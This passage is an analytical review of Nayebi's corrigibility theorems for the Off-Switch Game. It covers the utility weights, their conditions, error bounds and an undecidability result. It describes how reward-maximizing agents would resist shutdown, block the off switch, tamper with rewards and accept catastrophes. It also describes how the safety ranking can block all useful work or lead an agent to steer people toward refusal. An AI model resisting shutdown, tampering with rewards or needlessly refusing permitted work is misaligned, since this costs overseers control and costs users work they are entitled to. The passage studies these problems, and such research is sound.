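Nayebi first proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment with three features. The agent has an off action, after which every reward is zero. It also has a way to replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. Finally, there are catastrophic states that people consider bad but that the reward function scores as positive. In such environments, a reward-maximizing agent stays on whenever it expects to gain by doing so, tampers with its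 rewards whenever it can, and accepts a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows it.

The proposed remedy gives the agent five separate utility terms. They apply to a version of the Off-Switch Game in which neither the agent nor the person sees the whole situation and the agent can send the person a message. As in the original game, the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off.

| Term | How it scores the agent | Range |
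| --- | --- | --- |
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | −1 or 1 |
| U₂, switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | −1 or 1 |
| U₄, caution | A penalty for changing how well various other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing | −1 to 0 |
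| U₅, task | The value of the result | −*B* to *B* |

The agent maximizes the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with the weights in descending order. They must also satisfy three conditions, in which *m* is the smallest penalty above zero that the caution term can give:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅

α₄ > 2*B*α₅/*m*

Nayebi argues that the weighted sum avoids the negative result, even though it is still a single number, because the gaps between the weights make the safety terms dominate the task. It also helps that the one-step game has no move for tampering with rewards. In the version published in 2026, the caution term also penalizes changes to the agent's own values.

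### Why any safety gain outweighs the whole task

Suppose the task's value ranges from −4 to 4 units, so *B* is 4, and suppose α₅ is 1 and *m* is 0.1. The third condition then requires α₄ to be more than 80. Weights of 127, 83, 82, 81 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. Consider two options in which the agent waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. One has the smallest possible nonzero impact on other goals and the best possible task result, and the other has no impact and the worst possible task result.

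| Weighted score | Slight impact, best result | No impact, worst result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | 127 | 127 |
| Switch access | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 82 | 82 |
| Caution | −8.1 | 0 |
| Task | 4 | −4 |
| Total | 204.9 | 205 |

The agent chooses the worst result. Blocking the shutdown button, as in the running example, would gain 0.3 units of output, but acting without approval would lose 254 on the deference term alone, so the agent will not do it.

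These weights are easier to set than the constant *c*, which had to fall within a narrow range. In the one-step game, each weight only has to be large enough, but the designers still need to know *B* in advance. If a task turned out to be worth 20 units and they hadn't adjusted the weights, the agent would accept the penalty of 8.1 to get it. They would need an α₄ of more than 400 to restore the ranking.

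### How much useful work the ranking rules out

The table shows a loss of 8 units, the whole range of the task, so the ranking can in principle rule out all useful work. How much it rules out in practice depends on what the caution term measures. Most work changes something, so if the term registers every change, the agent prefers to do no useful work. The 2026 version mentions a form of the term that ignores impacts below a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.1, the agent in the example would take the better result. The designers then have to decide how much impact useful work may have, much as they had to choose the scale of U_S under causal indifference.

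The deference term restricts the agent further by preventing it from ever acting without approval. In the Off-Switch Game, when a robot faced a person with an error rate of 0.7, its expected utility was 2 from acting, 0 from switching itself off and −1 from waiting. Nayebi's agent would still wait in that situation, because switching itself off lowers its deference score as much as acting does.

In the proof of the one-step theorem, the agent always waits, so it can choose only what to say. The task term affects that choice only when more than one truthful message has the least impact. The ranking could even work against the task. If the approved work would have some impact and a refusal would have none, the agent has a reason to pick true statements that lead the person to refuse.

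The theorem establishes only a weaker version of the fifth requirement in the restated list, because the task utility ranks only the options that the other terms allow. Before anyone presses the shutdown button, the agent may therefore behave quite unlike a normal maximizer of U_N.

Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people implies the other. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the person approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent takes the action and produces −2. An agent that disables its switch and then does something mildly helpful produces a benefit without being corrigible. To guarantee an expected task utility of at least zero, Nayebi borrows Carey and Everitt's assumptions that the person is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. This guarantee again rules out expected harm without setting a standard for useful work.

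### What the theorems guarantee for learned terms and longer tasks

In practice, the agent would have to learn its five terms from data, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. In one step, the chance that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

The three Δs measure how far the weights exceed the minimums that the conditions set. The model error is the largest error in the weighted sum, so larger weights also magnify errors in the terms they multiply. If the smallest impact is 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the deference term, which ranges from −1 to 1, pushes the bound above 60% whatever weights the designers choose. The agent might behave much better than the theorem guarantees.

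The extension to many rounds covers the fourth desideratum by stipulating that every new agent inherits the same five terms. It also needs larger gaps between the weights, because a choice in one round can affect all later rewards. Each Δ must exceed 2*R*γ/(1 − γ), where *R* is the sum of the first four weights plus *B*α₅, and γ is the weight on the next round's reward relative to this one's. Nayebi notes that raising α₁ can make Δ₁ large enough only if γ is below 0.5, and suggests clipping the rewards otherwise.

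The condition on Δ₃ is much stricter. Δ₃ can be at most α₄, but the required order of the weights makes *R* more than 4.5 times α₄. Without clipping, γ must therefore be below 0.1, which makes the agent too impatient for work that needs preparation.

The guarantee of benefit over many rounds hardly ever applies. It requires the expected task utility in every safe situation to be at least *B*, which is also the maximum, so the agent must always get the best possible result. Even then, the formula guarantees a benefit only if there are no errors.

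The 2025 version calls the framework "implementable". The 2026 version claims a complete formal solution within the Off-Switch Game but says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. The 2026 description seems fairer. Still, the one-step theorem shows that a strict ranking can keep an agent deferential even when its task gives it a reason not to defer.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every tampered-with agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate the corrigibility requirements. For any computer program, one can build an agent that violates them exactly when that program stops. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The result doesn't rule out checking particular agents, or checking any agent's behavior over a fixed number of steps. Nayebi proves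 that a randomized procedure can do the fixed-length check efficiently and report only whether the agent is safe, without revealing its internal workings or its users' data.
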